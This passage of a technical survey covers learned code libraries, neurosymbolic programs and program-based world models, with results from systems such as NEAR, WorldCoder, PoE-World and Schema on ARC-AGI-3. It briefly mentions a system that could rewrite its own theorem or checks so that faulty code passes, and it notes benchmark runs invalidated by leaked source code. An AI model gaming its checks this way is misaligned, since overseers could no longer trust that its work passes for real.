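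Tests can show whether an edit has broken anything. If someone changes `double` to `e*e` by mistake, a test of the first rule at `a = 1` still passes, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal, but the other three rules give wrong answers. So the system should run the stored examples for every program that calls the function, directly or indirectly. This tests a shared function more thoroughly than code used in only one program.

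Librarian accepts a rewritten program only if it passes at least as many tests as the original, and otherwise keeps the old code. A change that fixes one test and breaks another leaves the total unchanged, so this rule allows it. To protect existing behaviour, the rule would need to require that every test the original passed still passes.

A proof covers inputs that no one has tested. The theorem that `double(e)` equals `2*e` for every number rules out both `3*e` and `e*e`. When VeriBase changes a shared piece of code, it updates the theorems and programs that depend on it, and Lean rechecks them. If the check fails, VeriBase repairs or reverses the edit. The check works only if some requirements stay fixed, because a system that could rewrite the theorem to suit `3*e` would also pass. VeriBase therefore keeps each task's original specification and main theorem unchanged while making code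 and proofs more general.

Solving old tasks again tests whether the learner can still do them, even if the old programs no longer work. After the change to `3*e`, the stored program `double(c+3)` fails, but a new search may find `2*(c+3)`. The learner can then still do the task, and the new solution can replace the old one. If the search finds nothing, the learner has lost an ability. The Curator makes a related check when it changes its model. It plans for goals that the previous model could achieve and carries out the new plans. Such searches take longer than rerunning programs, and they protect only the tasks that the system has kept.

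Xu and colleagues note that people could inspect and edit a library like EvoLib's, but leave studying this to future work. A person who edits a function also has to keep its name accurate. If all four rules should triple, the edit `double(e) = 3*e` can pass every test, but a language model that relies on names may later call the function to double something. After such an edit, the system therefore needs to rerun a step like AutoDoc on the function and any others whose descriptions mention it.

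## Neurosymbolic programs: where the neural parts sit

A neurosymbolic program is a program learned or run with the help of neural networks. The functions in a learned library are ordinary code, so someone who doubts a function's name can read its body. A neural network can't be checked this way, because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of fitted numbers.

In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri groups these systems by how they learn. In neural-guided search, a network helps select which programs to try. Neural relaxation temporarily replaces parts of a program with smooth functions that are easier to train. Distillation trains a network first, then searches for a program that imitates it. Some other methods use programs to guide a network's training, and others collect reusable components, as DreamCoder does.

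These categories do not settle what is left to read at the end. Distillation may start from a large network and still produce ordinary code, while the system HOUDINI builds a library whose components are themselves networks. For inspection and editing, it matters more what the network does in the finished system. The counter can illustrate the possibilities:

| Role of the network | Example | What the code shows | What an edit to the code can't change |
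|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes the program | `x*2` | the whole rule | nothing is out of reach |
| Is a part of the program | `x*network(x)` | that the result is a multiple of `x`, but not which | how the network picks the multiple |
| Supplies the symbols | `read(photo)*2` | the rule, but not whether the number is right | a misread photo |

### A network that proposes programs

A network can help find a program and then play no part in running it. Language models that write candidate programs work this way, but they often break the rules of languages that were rare in their training data. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Narcissus*, use a model's attempts as hints for an ordinary search:

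1. The system asks a language model for several programs, giving it the grammar and the examples.
2. It turns each attempt into a syntax tree and replaces any part that breaks the grammar with a gap.
3. It adds fragments that occur at least twice to the grammar, so that the search can insert each one in a single step.
4. It searches the extended grammar, guided by the attempts, and stops at the first program that fits the examples.

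The last step may involve millions of choices, and the system makes them without calling the language model. It scores each way to fill a gap by adding the share of attempts with the same surroundings that filled the gap that way to the share of all attempts that used that piece anywhere. Suppose three attempts at the counter are `x*2`, two are `x+x`, and the search has reached `x*?`. All three attempts that multiply put `2` in this gap, so `2` scores 3/3 + 3/5 = 1.6, while `x` scores 0/3 + 5/5 = 1. An earlier system, *HYSYNTH* (2024), ignored the surroundings. In this example, a plain count of symbols would favour `x`, which appears seven times, over `2`, which appears three times.

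Every option also gets a fixed minimum score, so an operator that no attempt used stays available. Bad hints therefore delay finding the right program but don't rule it out, though a version of the search that keeps only the best candidates can still discard it. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, Narcissus solved 40% of tasks, compared with 13% for the model's own attempts. The search also split tasks into cases, so the hints may not explain the whole difference.

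A person can read and edit all of the resulting code, but she can't see why she got this program rather than another that fits equally well. In Chan and Cotterell's method, the learner stops asking questions once one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the total weight. They prove that it returns a wrong group only if that group began with more weight than the right one and fits every answer so far. The starting weights come from a language model, and their poor calibration limited the method's accuracy.

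### Fitting the numbers inside a program

Some programs contain parts whose behaviour depends on fitted numbers. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, present NEAR, which learns a program's structure α and its numbers θ together. It looks for the pair that minimises

λ × cost(α) + error(α, θ),

where the cost grows with the size of the structure and λ sets how much simplicity counts.

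NEAR fits the numbers by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error. This needs a smooth program, but the output of an ordinary `if` can jump when its condition changes. NEAR therefore treats `if a > 0 then b else c` as a weighted average,

σ(β*a*) × *b* + (1 − σ(β*a*)) × *c*,

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply one branch takes over.

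To find the structure, NEAR starts with an empty program and fills its gaps one at a time:

1. It puts a neural network into each gap of an unfinished program.
2. It trains the networks and the program's own numbers together.
3. It takes the remaining error as an estimate of the best that any completion could achieve. A large enough network can imitate whatever code might fill the gap, so real code should do little better.
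4. It adds the cost of the structure so far, and continues with the unfinished program that has the lowest total.

The networks are gone once code has filled every gap. In one experiment, NEAR learned to recognise when one mouse sniffs another from measurements of their movements. Its program has this form, with the acceleration formula shortened:

`if 0.0217*distance - 0.2785 > 0 then acceleration_score else 1.822 - 0.2143*distance`

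The program was right 87% of the time, compared with 89% for a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences. A biologist can see that distance determines which formula gets more weight, and that the two get equal weight at a distance of about 12.8. She can move that point by editing one number, though the next round of fitting may overwrite her edit unless the system holds the number fixed. This `if` takes a weighted average of the two formulas. If β were 1, the formula for close mice would get only 54% of the weight at a distance of 5.

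Simpler programs were easier to read but less accurate. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of the sniffs and raises few false alarms. A very short program scored 0.22, a longer one 0.46 and the recurrent network 0.48. The short program used only the mice's positions in the cage. That weakness is easy to spot because the program is so short, but the researchers found the longer program harder to interpret. They did not test whether biologists could interpret either program.

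NEAR's finished programs contain only weighted sums, which a person can work through by hand. HOUDINI keeps trained networks in its programs. A reader can see that such a program applies a network to every item in a list, but has to test the network to learn what it computes.

### Physical laws with fitted constants

*VisualPatchWorld* leaves the form of a physical law to a language model and the constants to numerical optimisation. It learns how objects move in simulated control tasks from recorded states, which list the objects and their positions:

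1. A language model sees the variables, their ranges and 16 example transitions. It writes six programs that differ in the form of the law, each with up to 12 named constants.
2. An optimiser fits each program's constants to the recordings.
3. The system runs the programs on recordings it has held back, and keeps the one with the lowest error over five steps.
4. A planner uses that program to predict the results of possible actions and choose among them.

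The separation matters because no constants can repair a law of the wrong form. In the task Reacher, a flat arm with two links has to bring its fingertip to a target. If the links have lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂ and the joints have angles *a* and *b*, the fingertip is at

*x* = *L*₁ cos *a* + *L*₂ cos(*a* + *b*)

*y* = *L*₁ sin *a* + *L*₂ sin(*a* + *b*).

Six earlier systems that also use language models to write world models missed this relation. Their programs moved the fingertip in *x* and *y* as though it were a free point. Each link is 0.12 metres long, so a straight arm along the *x* axis has its fingertip at (0.24, 0). A quarter turn at the shoulder takes the fingertip to (0, 0.24), and a second quarter turn takes it to (−0.24, 0). The same action raises *y* by 0.24 the first time and lowers it by 0.24 the second, so no fixed multiple of the action can produce both changes.

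The researchers could diagnose this because the programs were readable. They ran the six systems with three language models, and none of the 17 programs that loaded contained a sine or cosine. With a neural world model, they would have seen the wrong predictions but not the missing mechanism behind them. They could also see from the constants that the best free-point program among the new system's own proposals had shrunk its response to actions almost to zero, so its fingertip barely moved.

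With the language model Qwen3.5, the new system selected the correct law in every run and fitted the link lengths to within 3%. Qwen3-Coder never proposed the law, and its success rate was 16.4%, the same as that of a program that predicts no change. Its success rate rose to 84.4% when it first wrote a list of 24 standard mechanisms from mechanics and robotics.

Reacher still needed the elbow's limit, and PushT, in which a disc has to push a T-shaped block into position, needed a much better account of contact. The researchers added a revision stage. The language model writes functions for events such as contact, and repairs them until they pass physics tests, for example that objects do not overlap. Other code works out shapes and joint limits from the recordings. The language model then revises the program over four rounds. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs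 with Qwen3.5:

| Task | Before revision | After revision | Planning with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 12.8 | 92.3 | 96.8 |
| Reacher | 88.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Moving a cube | 81.6 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| Moving between two rooms | 94.3 | 94.5 | 100.0 |

The PushT revision began from improved programs that already scored about 21%, so it accounts for slightly less of the gain than the table suggests. Its success also depended on the language model. The PushT score reached only 51.2% and 59.6% with the other two models, neither of which wrote a contact function that passed all the tests.

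On Reacher, two runs found the same law with nearly the same constants, but only one program stopped the elbow close to its real limit. Adding that stop to the other program made it perform as well as the true simulator, and deleting it from the first reduced success to 82.8%. The error on held-out recordings hardly changed, because the arm seldom reached its limit in those recordings.

Named constants can mislead a reader. In an earlier PushT experiment, the programs had a wrong rule for how the disc responds to commands, and the optimiser compensated by distorting other constants. Friction came out as low as −0.13, which is physically impossible, and the block's mass fell to 0.0003. Correcting only the disc rule lowered success from an average of 80% to 52%, because the contact constants were still compensating for the old mistake. Although the disc and contact code were separate, fitting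 had made them depend on each other. Correcting one part of such a program may therefore require refitting the rest.

### Correct rules with faulty symbols

Suppose a network reads the counter from photographs. Someone presses the switch when the counter shows 3, and it changes to 6, but the network misreads the 6 as 9. Of the eight original programs, only `x*x` fits these readings, so the learner keeps it and discards the correct program, `x*2`.

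*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in programs that edit photographs. One program finds people next to baseball bats and crops the picture around them. On one photograph the object detector missed a bat, so the correct program returned one person too few and appeared to contradict the user's example.

Their tool, SmartLabel, replaces each reading with a set of possible readings. It uses conformal prediction, which tests a network on examples with known answers to determine how large the sets must be to contain the correct reading with a chosen probability. If the set for the counter is {6, 9}, both `x*2` and `x*x` remain possible. SmartLabel can then prompt the user for another example or for the correct reading of a photograph. Like Socrates, it prioritizes questions that eliminate many programs whatever the answer.

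In the experiments, more than half of the inputs in the two photograph domains contained at least one detection error, as did 13% of the inputs with photographed digits. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of runs, compared with 65% and 58% for two methods that treated the network's predictions as correct. It needed 4.9 questions on average, while a variant that used the network's confidence to choose questions needed 7.9, partly because the network sometimes assigned high confidence to wrong predictions. The users were simulated and always answered correctly. Finding the right program doesn't fix the detector, which may still miss bats in new photographs.

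The danger is greater when a network learns its symbols only from the program's final answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as when a system gives accurate answers that follow its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network sees three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

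They also discuss a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time. Suppose someone then adapts the rule for an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. The new rule is correct, but the vehicle drives at pedestrians because the network labels them as red lights. Before making such an edit, a person needs to check that the network applies the symbols correctly. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a network that misjudged an object's size without affecting the answer, because the program ignored that object.

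Explicit symbols do make such errors easier to locate. The revised Reacher program in *VisualPatchWorld* succeeded every time when it received joint angles from the simulator, but only 54.8% of the time when the angles were estimated from camera images. Two poses of the arm can put the fingertip in the same place, and the image processing often chose the one with the elbow bent the wrong way. It used colours and geometry rather than a neural network, but a network that made the same mistake would cause the same failures. Comparing both poses with the visible links restored success to 100% with no change to the program.

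### A short program with one large network

Chaudhuri argues that interpreting a program amounts to reading its code step by step and understanding the language's basic operations. This is hard for a program such as `predict(photo)`, where a single network takes a photograph of the counter and returns the next number. A reader can't tell from the code whether the network doubles or squares the number on the counter. A learner that favors programs with fewer syntax-tree nodes would choose `predict(photo)` over `read(photo)*2`, unless it also counted the size of the network.

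Real systems often lie between these extremes. ViperGPT answers questions about images with Python programs that call several vision modules. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) found that one of ViperGPT's five modules, the large network BLIP-2, often outperformed the whole system or accounted for most of its performance. Yet ViperGPT kept about 84–87% of its performance without BLIP-2, so the other modules could largely substitute for it. The code shows which modules a program calls, but learning how much one mattered required removing it and measuring the result.

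*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024) argues that neural modules make a program non-interpretable, and proposes using language models with written prompts instead. A prompt such as "Does this bird have a curved beak?" states what the module is for, and a person can edit it in plain English. But the prompt, like a function's name, does not guarantee what the module will do. Similarly, Marra and colleagues argue that a trace of the symbolic steps faithfully explains how the program used its symbols, but not how the network produced them.

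The code around a network can still guarantee some of the program's behaviour. `max(0, predict(photo))` never returns a negative number, whatever the network outputs. Chaudhuri describes verification methods that use this idea to check that the whole program stays safe for any network output. But someone who wants `predict` to triple the number instead of doubling it has no `2` to replace. She has to add code around the network, swap it for another module or retrain it, and retraining may change its answers for unrelated photographs.

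## World models written as programs

A learner can correct a world model written entirely in ordinary code without retraining a network. It rewrites the faulty rule and runs the new program on everything it has recorded. A language model usually writes the program. Li and colleagues contrast this with using the language model itself to predict the next state. They report that models trained to do so predict about 99% of single steps correctly in some structured text environments, so code is not always necessary for accuracy. But a program applies the same rule every time, and a person can read and test that rule.

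### Predicting, comparing and replaying

The basic method comes from counterexample-guided synthesis. One component proposes a program that fits the examples, and another looks for a case where the program fails. This counterexample joins the other examples, and the search continues. A learner that explores a world gets its counterexamples from its own wrong predictions:

1. It runs its program to predict what an action will do.
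2. It takes the action, records the result and compares it with the prediction.
3. If they differ, it gives the recorded step to the language model as a counterexample.
4. The language model revises the program.
5. The learner runs the revised program on all recorded interactions, which is the replay check. If any prediction is wrong, it returns to step 4.

Suppose the counter's first press turns 2 into 4, and the learner explains this with `x+2`. When the counter is at 3, this program predicts 5, but the press produces 6. The language model might change the program to `x+3`, which explains the latest press. The replay check rejects this revision because it turns 2 into 5 instead of 4, but it accepts `x*2`, which matches both presses.

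Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, define the check by the set of mismatches between a program *P* and a history *H*:

mismatches(*P*, *H*) = {*i* : *P*'s prediction for step *i* differs from the recorded result}.

The program passes if this set is empty, but a program that fits its examples can still be wrong. The program "return 6 if `x` is 3, otherwise `x+2`" also passes on the two presses, and it predicts 7 when `x` is 5. The replay check tests whether one program belongs to the version space but doesn't show which other programs the space contains.

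Some worlds also have a hidden state. If the switch worked only on every second press, the number on the counter would not show whether the next press will work. The program then needs a memory, which it updates at each step:

(prediction, new memory) = *P*(memory, observation, action).

To check such a program, the learner has to replay the steps in order and rebuild the memory as it goes.

### One program: WorldCoder

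In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write a world model as a single Python program. The program describes the world as a set of objects with positions and other properties. One function predicts the next state, and another predicts the reward and whether the agent has reached its goal. Because the functions are separate, only the second has to change when the agent is given a new goal.

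WorldCoder looks for a program that correctly predicts every recorded step and is optimistic, meaning that some sequence of actions reaches the goal according to the program. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never received a reward. It might write a reward function that rewards touching the key. If it then touches the key and gets no reward, it has still found the key, and it revises the program, which no longer fits the record.

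Optimism makes the code harder to trust as a description of what the agent knows. An invented reward looks the same in Python as one the agent has received, so a reader has to check the record to tell them apart.

The two conditions also give a guarantee. Let *D* be the largest number of actions needed to get from any state to any other by the shortest route. Let *K* be the size of the largest set of observations in which, for each one, some program in the hypothesis space explains all the others but not that one. Tang and colleagues prove that the agent reaches its goal within

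*D* × (*K* + 1)

actions. If *D* is 10 and *K* is 5, the limit is 60. Each optimistic plan either succeeds or produces a counterexample within *D* actions, and there can be at most *K* counterexamples. The proof assumes a perfect planner, a deterministic world, and a learner that always finds a program meeting both conditions. It also says little about unrestricted Python, where a program can make an exception for any single observation, so *K* can be as large as the number of different situations.

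After 50 actions in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder had built a model that also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4 had prior knowledge of Sokoban but solved only about 15% of basic levels when it had to choose each move itself. The researchers also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned this rule too. Learning the game cost about $15 in calls to the language model, and the agent could then play without further calls.

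For AlfWorld, a simulated household, WorldCoder wrote more than 250 lines of code. It usually completed a task on its first attempt, after about 20 exploratory steps. Without the optimism condition, it completed none of the tasks.

### Abstract actions above the code: TheoryCoder-2

Planning with a program that predicts one step at a time requires a long search. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) presents TheoryCoder-2, which adds a second layer, made up of abstract actions called operators. Each operator has preconditions and effects. For example, "unlock" might require the agent to hold a key and result in the door being unlocked.

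In TheoryCoder-2, a language model writes the operators, the Python world model, and small functions that test whether a condition such as "door unlocked" holds in a given state. One planner finds a sequence of operators that reaches the goal, and a second planner then uses the Python model to turn each operator into basic moves such as "up" and "left". In the system's predecessor, people had to write the operators and the tests by hand.

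TheoryCoder-2 learned to pick up keys and unlock doors in two simple levels, then had to combine these skills in three layouts of a harder one. It solved two of the three, more than any other method in the comparison, and used about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each layout, while WorldCoder used about 120,000. Over all 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used 121,529 tokens, compared with 268,241 when it had to start afresh in each environment and 437,719 for WorldCoder.

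The operators are a short summary of what the agent can do, but the summary is reliable only if the test functions are correct, and these proved brittle. When the game represented doors as objects named `open_door` and `closed_door`, the language model wrote tests that wrongly assumed an open door would disappear from the state. The tests were consistently correct once each door was a single object with "closed" and "locked" properties.

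### Many weighted rules: PoE-World

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the single program with hundreds of small ones, which they call experts. Each expert is a rule about one aspect of the world. One of their examples makes the player jump at a certain speed if the player is on a platform and presses the "fire" button. The system learns in four steps:

1. Add rules. A language model looks at short stretches of recorded play, suggests causes for each change in English, and turns each suggestion into a Python function.
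2. Weight the rules. An optimiser chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable.
3. Prune the rules. The system deletes every rule whose weight is below 0.01.
4. Repeat these steps when new observations arrive.

Each rule assigns a probability to every possible outcome *o*. The model multiplies these probabilities, after raising each to the power of its rule's weight θ:

*p*(*o*) ∝ *p*₁(*o*)<sup>θ₁</sup> × *p*₂(*o*)<sup>θ₂</sup> × … × *p*ₙ(*o*)<sup>θₙ</sup>.

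It then scales the results so they add up to 1. A rule that does not apply gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect on the prediction.

Suppose the player may fall or stay put. Rule A gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and rule B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If both rules have a weight of 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for falling and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for staying put. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31.

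| Rules in the model | Player falls | Player stays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| A and B, with B's weight doubled | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Removing B restores A's original prediction exactly. Doubling B's weight squares its probabilities, which makes staying put the more likely outcome without changing either rule. Adding a second copy of B would have the same effect. As with the fitted constants described earlier, removing B from a larger model may require refitting the other weights, and the next round of fitting may overwrite a weight set by hand.

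Piriyakulkij and colleagues kept the rules independent by letting each one read the whole history of the game instead of a shared hidden state. Adding a shared variable, such as "how long the player has been falling", would change the inputs of every rule.

The researchers tested PoE-World on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Software supplied the positions and speeds of the objects, and the researchers had to correct its errors by hand for each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of ropes, ladders and a moving skull to reach a key. PoE-World learned from a demonstration of less than a minute that never reached the key, followed by at most 3,000 steps of its own play. It then collected the key, which is worth 100 points, in both the original room and a rearranged version with more enemies. WorldCoder scored zero in both versions, as did a standard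 reinforcement learning method after 20 million steps.

The result was unreliable. Planning succeeded in only five of nine attempts in the original room and four of nine in the rearranged one. On random frames, the model predicted the complete next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. The model still lost at Pong by about 12 points on average, while the reinforcement learning method won by 17 after its 20 million steps.

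Some of the success came from additional constraints on which scenes are possible, such as the rule that the player's feet must line up with the top of a conveyor belt. Without these constraints, only two of nine attempts succeeded in each version, though the accuracy of single predictions hardly changed. The constraints appear to keep small errors from making a long plan useless.

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. The shorter program was easier to read but badly wrong. It let the player fly around the room and included bullets that don't exist in the game. A person can read any single rule in the longer program in a minute, but to predict what happens next, she has to find every rule that applies and combine their probabilities according to their weights. A tool could list the relevant rules for her. Piriyakulkij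 and colleagues describe the model as an interpretable interface to the agent's beliefs, but they did not test whether people can use it.

### A workspace of programs: Schema

Schema is a harness, meaning software that connects a language model to tools and to its environment. The model has a workspace for programs, notes and helper scripts, and the harness records every step of the game in a history. WorldCoder and PoE-World follow fixed procedures for revising their programs, but in Schema the model decides when to edit its program, replay the history, search for a plan or try something new.

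When the model commits to a plan, Schema carries it out one action at a time. Before each action, it runs the program to predict the result. If the actual result differs, Schema cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

In one word game, for example, the agent had to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d followed a hidden rule. The string `a` was valid, so the agent wrote a program that accepted strings ending in `a`. Then `ba` turned out to be invalid, so the agent required strings to start and end with `a`. When `ac` turned out to be valid, the agent replaced its rule with one requiring more `a`s than `b`s, and tested it on `baa`, `abba` and `cad`. All three results matched its predictions. The program also reproduced all 107 checkable steps, including those from earlier levels, and the agent then classified eight new strings correctly.

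The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its games take place on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, and the player gets neither rules nor a goal. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²).

An agent that needs twice as many actions as people do therefore scores 0.25. Later levels count for more. In a three-level game, the levels make up 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the total, so an agent that completes only the first two can score at most 50%.

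Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with ordinary coding harnesses, in which the same models could also keep notes and run code. The table gives the average score on the 25 public games in percent:

| Language model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 |

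With Fable 5, Schema completed all 183 levels and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Fable 5's training data ends in January 2026, before the games came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

To find out which parts of Schema mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. They used Opus 4.8 and the ten games that take people the most actions:

| Version of Schema | Score (%) |
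|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No replay check | 62.3 |
| No planning tools | 59.2 |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No checks while carrying out a plan | 52.4 |

In the game AR25, the player moves shapes and mirrors until the shapes and their reflections cover a target. Without the replay check, the agent revised its program to recognise a selected piece that was partly hidden. The revision helped on the current level, but the program then predicted only 1 of the 16 recorded steps from the first level correctly, down from all 16. Its agreement with the whole history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The complete system's final program for this game agreed with 267 of the 268 steps in its history (99.6%).

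Checks during a plan catch a different kind of mistake. In the game LS20, the agent believed it could refuel at the same station repeatedly and committed to a plan of 43 actions. The first action contradicted the program, because the station disappeared after use. Without the checks, the agent carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy.

An agent with a correct program can still use more actions than necessary if it plans badly. On a later level of LS20, the version without planning tools had a program that passed all 252 replay checks, but it needed 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the complete system.

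Schema's programs also stayed fairly compact over long periods. MazeBench is a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. After about 20,000 actions there, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept prose notes had 6,133. Early on, the agent had learned that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. When it reached a new ice maze almost 25,000 actions later, it added the room's layout to its program and left all 58 existing top-level functions and classes unchanged. The program then found a 38-action route to the gem, and every step went as predicted.

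### Does the gain come from the code or from the checks?

The version of Schema with prose notes also lost the tools that depend on code. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that an agent cannot run a prose rule on its history, so a mistaken rule can go unnoticed. A planner can't search with a prose rule either. The gap of 14 percentage points therefore combines the effect of using code with the effect of having those tools.

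Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had already combined a Python world model with replay checks and prompts to simplify the code. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), added these requirements one by one. Every version could run code, but the first only had to maintain a written description of the game. The table gives scores on the public games in percent:

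| Model and effort | Description only | Plus a program | Plus simplification | Plus replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program without replay checks lowered the score in three of the four settings. Maintaining a simulator takes effort, and planning with a wrong one can mislead the agent. The version with replay checks always did best, but sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more computation. It also had templates and other tools, which may explain part of its advantage. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

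The advantage may shrink as models improve. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version that kept only a description also completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with replay checks still scored higher and also completed every level at a lower effort setting.

An agent can also keep its world model as both prose and code. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that writes its account of a game's objects, rules and open questions in a prose rulebook, then turns the rulebook into Python. The planner may use the program only after the program has reproduced all 4,096 cells of every recorded frame. The rulebook gives people a readable account of the program, but the language model checks whether the two agree, so the rulebook could be wrong about a program that passes every replay.

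ARC-AGI-3's public games can no longer show which of these designs is best. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reports 100% on all 25 games with a similar system and Claude Opus 5. That score comes from replaying finished solutions after the agent had learned the games, so it does not measure how efficiently the agent learned them. An earlier perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked. On a set of unpublished games held by the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the basic harness and 99.9% in another, according to results listed by Zeng and colleagues.

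Wu also found gaps in the checks. If Kepler's program crashes or predicts nothing, the agent's action still goes ahead, with only a warning or a label. A replay check can only compare what the system has recorded. In the game SP80, Kepler at first stored the grid only after each movement had finished, and the agent failed to solve the last level in 19 sessions. It succeeded after Wu let it see the frames in between, which showed how a moving object changed direction. The later attempt also built on notes from the earlier ones, so the extra frames may not be the only reason it worked.

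## What happens when a program world model is changed

When the system Schema reached a new ice maze, it added the maze's layout to its program and left its existing functions unchanged. This one success doesn't show how much work a revision usually takes or how often it breaks something else. Several projects from 2026 tested this by changing a world, or asking for a change to one, and examining the revised program.

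### A rotated door, a new level and a slower clock

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, describe an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that keeps a Python world model, written notes, and statistics on how each type of object has behaved. They wanted to know whether the organisation of a program affects the cost of revising it. They switched off the part of the agent that chooses actions and supplied the same record of 757 actions from one game, g50t. A language model then wrote world models with three kinds of organisation:

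- Single function: one large function works out the changes to the whole world.
- Divided by type: each type of object has its own class, which contains the rules for that type.
- Flexible: a rule belongs to one type of object where the statistics make this easy, and otherwise goes into shared code.

For a local change, the researchers rotated the direction in which the game's sliding doors move by 90 degrees. For a global change, they made the game's timer count down on every third move instead of every second. They also measured the revisions that became necessary when later levels of the game introduced new objects and relations. The table gives average costs, where a round is one session in which the language model revises the program:

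| Change | Organisation | Lines changed | Program rewritten (%) | Rounds | Output tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Flexible | 4.8 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 25.6 |
| | Single function | 314.4 | 45.8 | 5.0 | 76.9 |
| | Divided by type | 229.6 | 27.5 | 5.0 | 71.7 |
| New level | Flexible | 107.5 | 25.9 | 4.7 | 101.5 |
| | Single function | 115.7 | 30.6 | 3.9 | 84.5 |
| | Divided by type | 146.3 | 34.0 | 5.1 | 117.8 |
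| Timer | Flexible | 100.3 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 39.8 |
| | Single function | 163.7 | 23.9 | 4.0 | 56.8 |
| | Divided by type | 145.1 | 17.4 | 4.0 | 56.4 |

When the doors changed, the flexible programs took by far the fewest changed lines to correct. The researchers compared ten matched repairs. The p-value of 0.002 is the lowest their test can produce with ten pairs, so the flexible program needed fewer changed lines than each alternative in every pair.

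Dividing programs by type should also have made the rule for doors easy to find, but the language model sometimes chose the wrong types when it had little evidence, and correcting them later meant rewriting much of the program. Some rules also don't clearly belong to one type. In g50t, a gate can move when any character steps onto a plate, so the rule could belong to the gate, the plate or the character. Among the programs divided by type, the more successful ones ended up with most such interactions in shared code.

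The advantage of the flexible programs shrank when a new level added objects that affected several existing ones, and the single-function programs needed the fewest rounds and tokens. For the timer, all three kinds of program needed four rounds, and the flexible programs used about 30% fewer tokens. The differences in changed lines could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.24).

The statistics may explain part of the flexible programs' success. In a game without randomness, the same action in the same situation must always have the same effect. Suppose the player has moved right successfully six times and stayed put four times. The agent's description of the situation must be missing something, such as whether there is a wall on the right. Courtis and colleagues score the uncertainty of such a group by

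1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (number of observations + 1).

The mixed group scores 1 − 6/11, or about 0.45. Splitting it by whether there is a wall gives two consistent groups, which score 1/7 and 1/5. The scores therefore show the language model which distinctions matter before it writes them into the code.

To test whether freedom alone was enough, the researchers also let the language model choose how to organise the code, without the statistics. These programs predicted 71.6% of unseen steps correctly, compared with 83.9% for the flexible programs, 73.2% for the single-function ones and 64.4% for those divided by type. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied widely. The researchers' tables do not show how much revision the programs written without statistics needed, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in revision for the doors came from the code's organisation.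 All these results come from one game, with one local and one global change.

### Four depths of edit

Ku and colleagues had coding agents edit much larger worlds. Their 110 tasks in Minecraft and Terraria fall into four depths, according to how many parts of the world have to work together. The table gives the percentage of edits that met every requirement:

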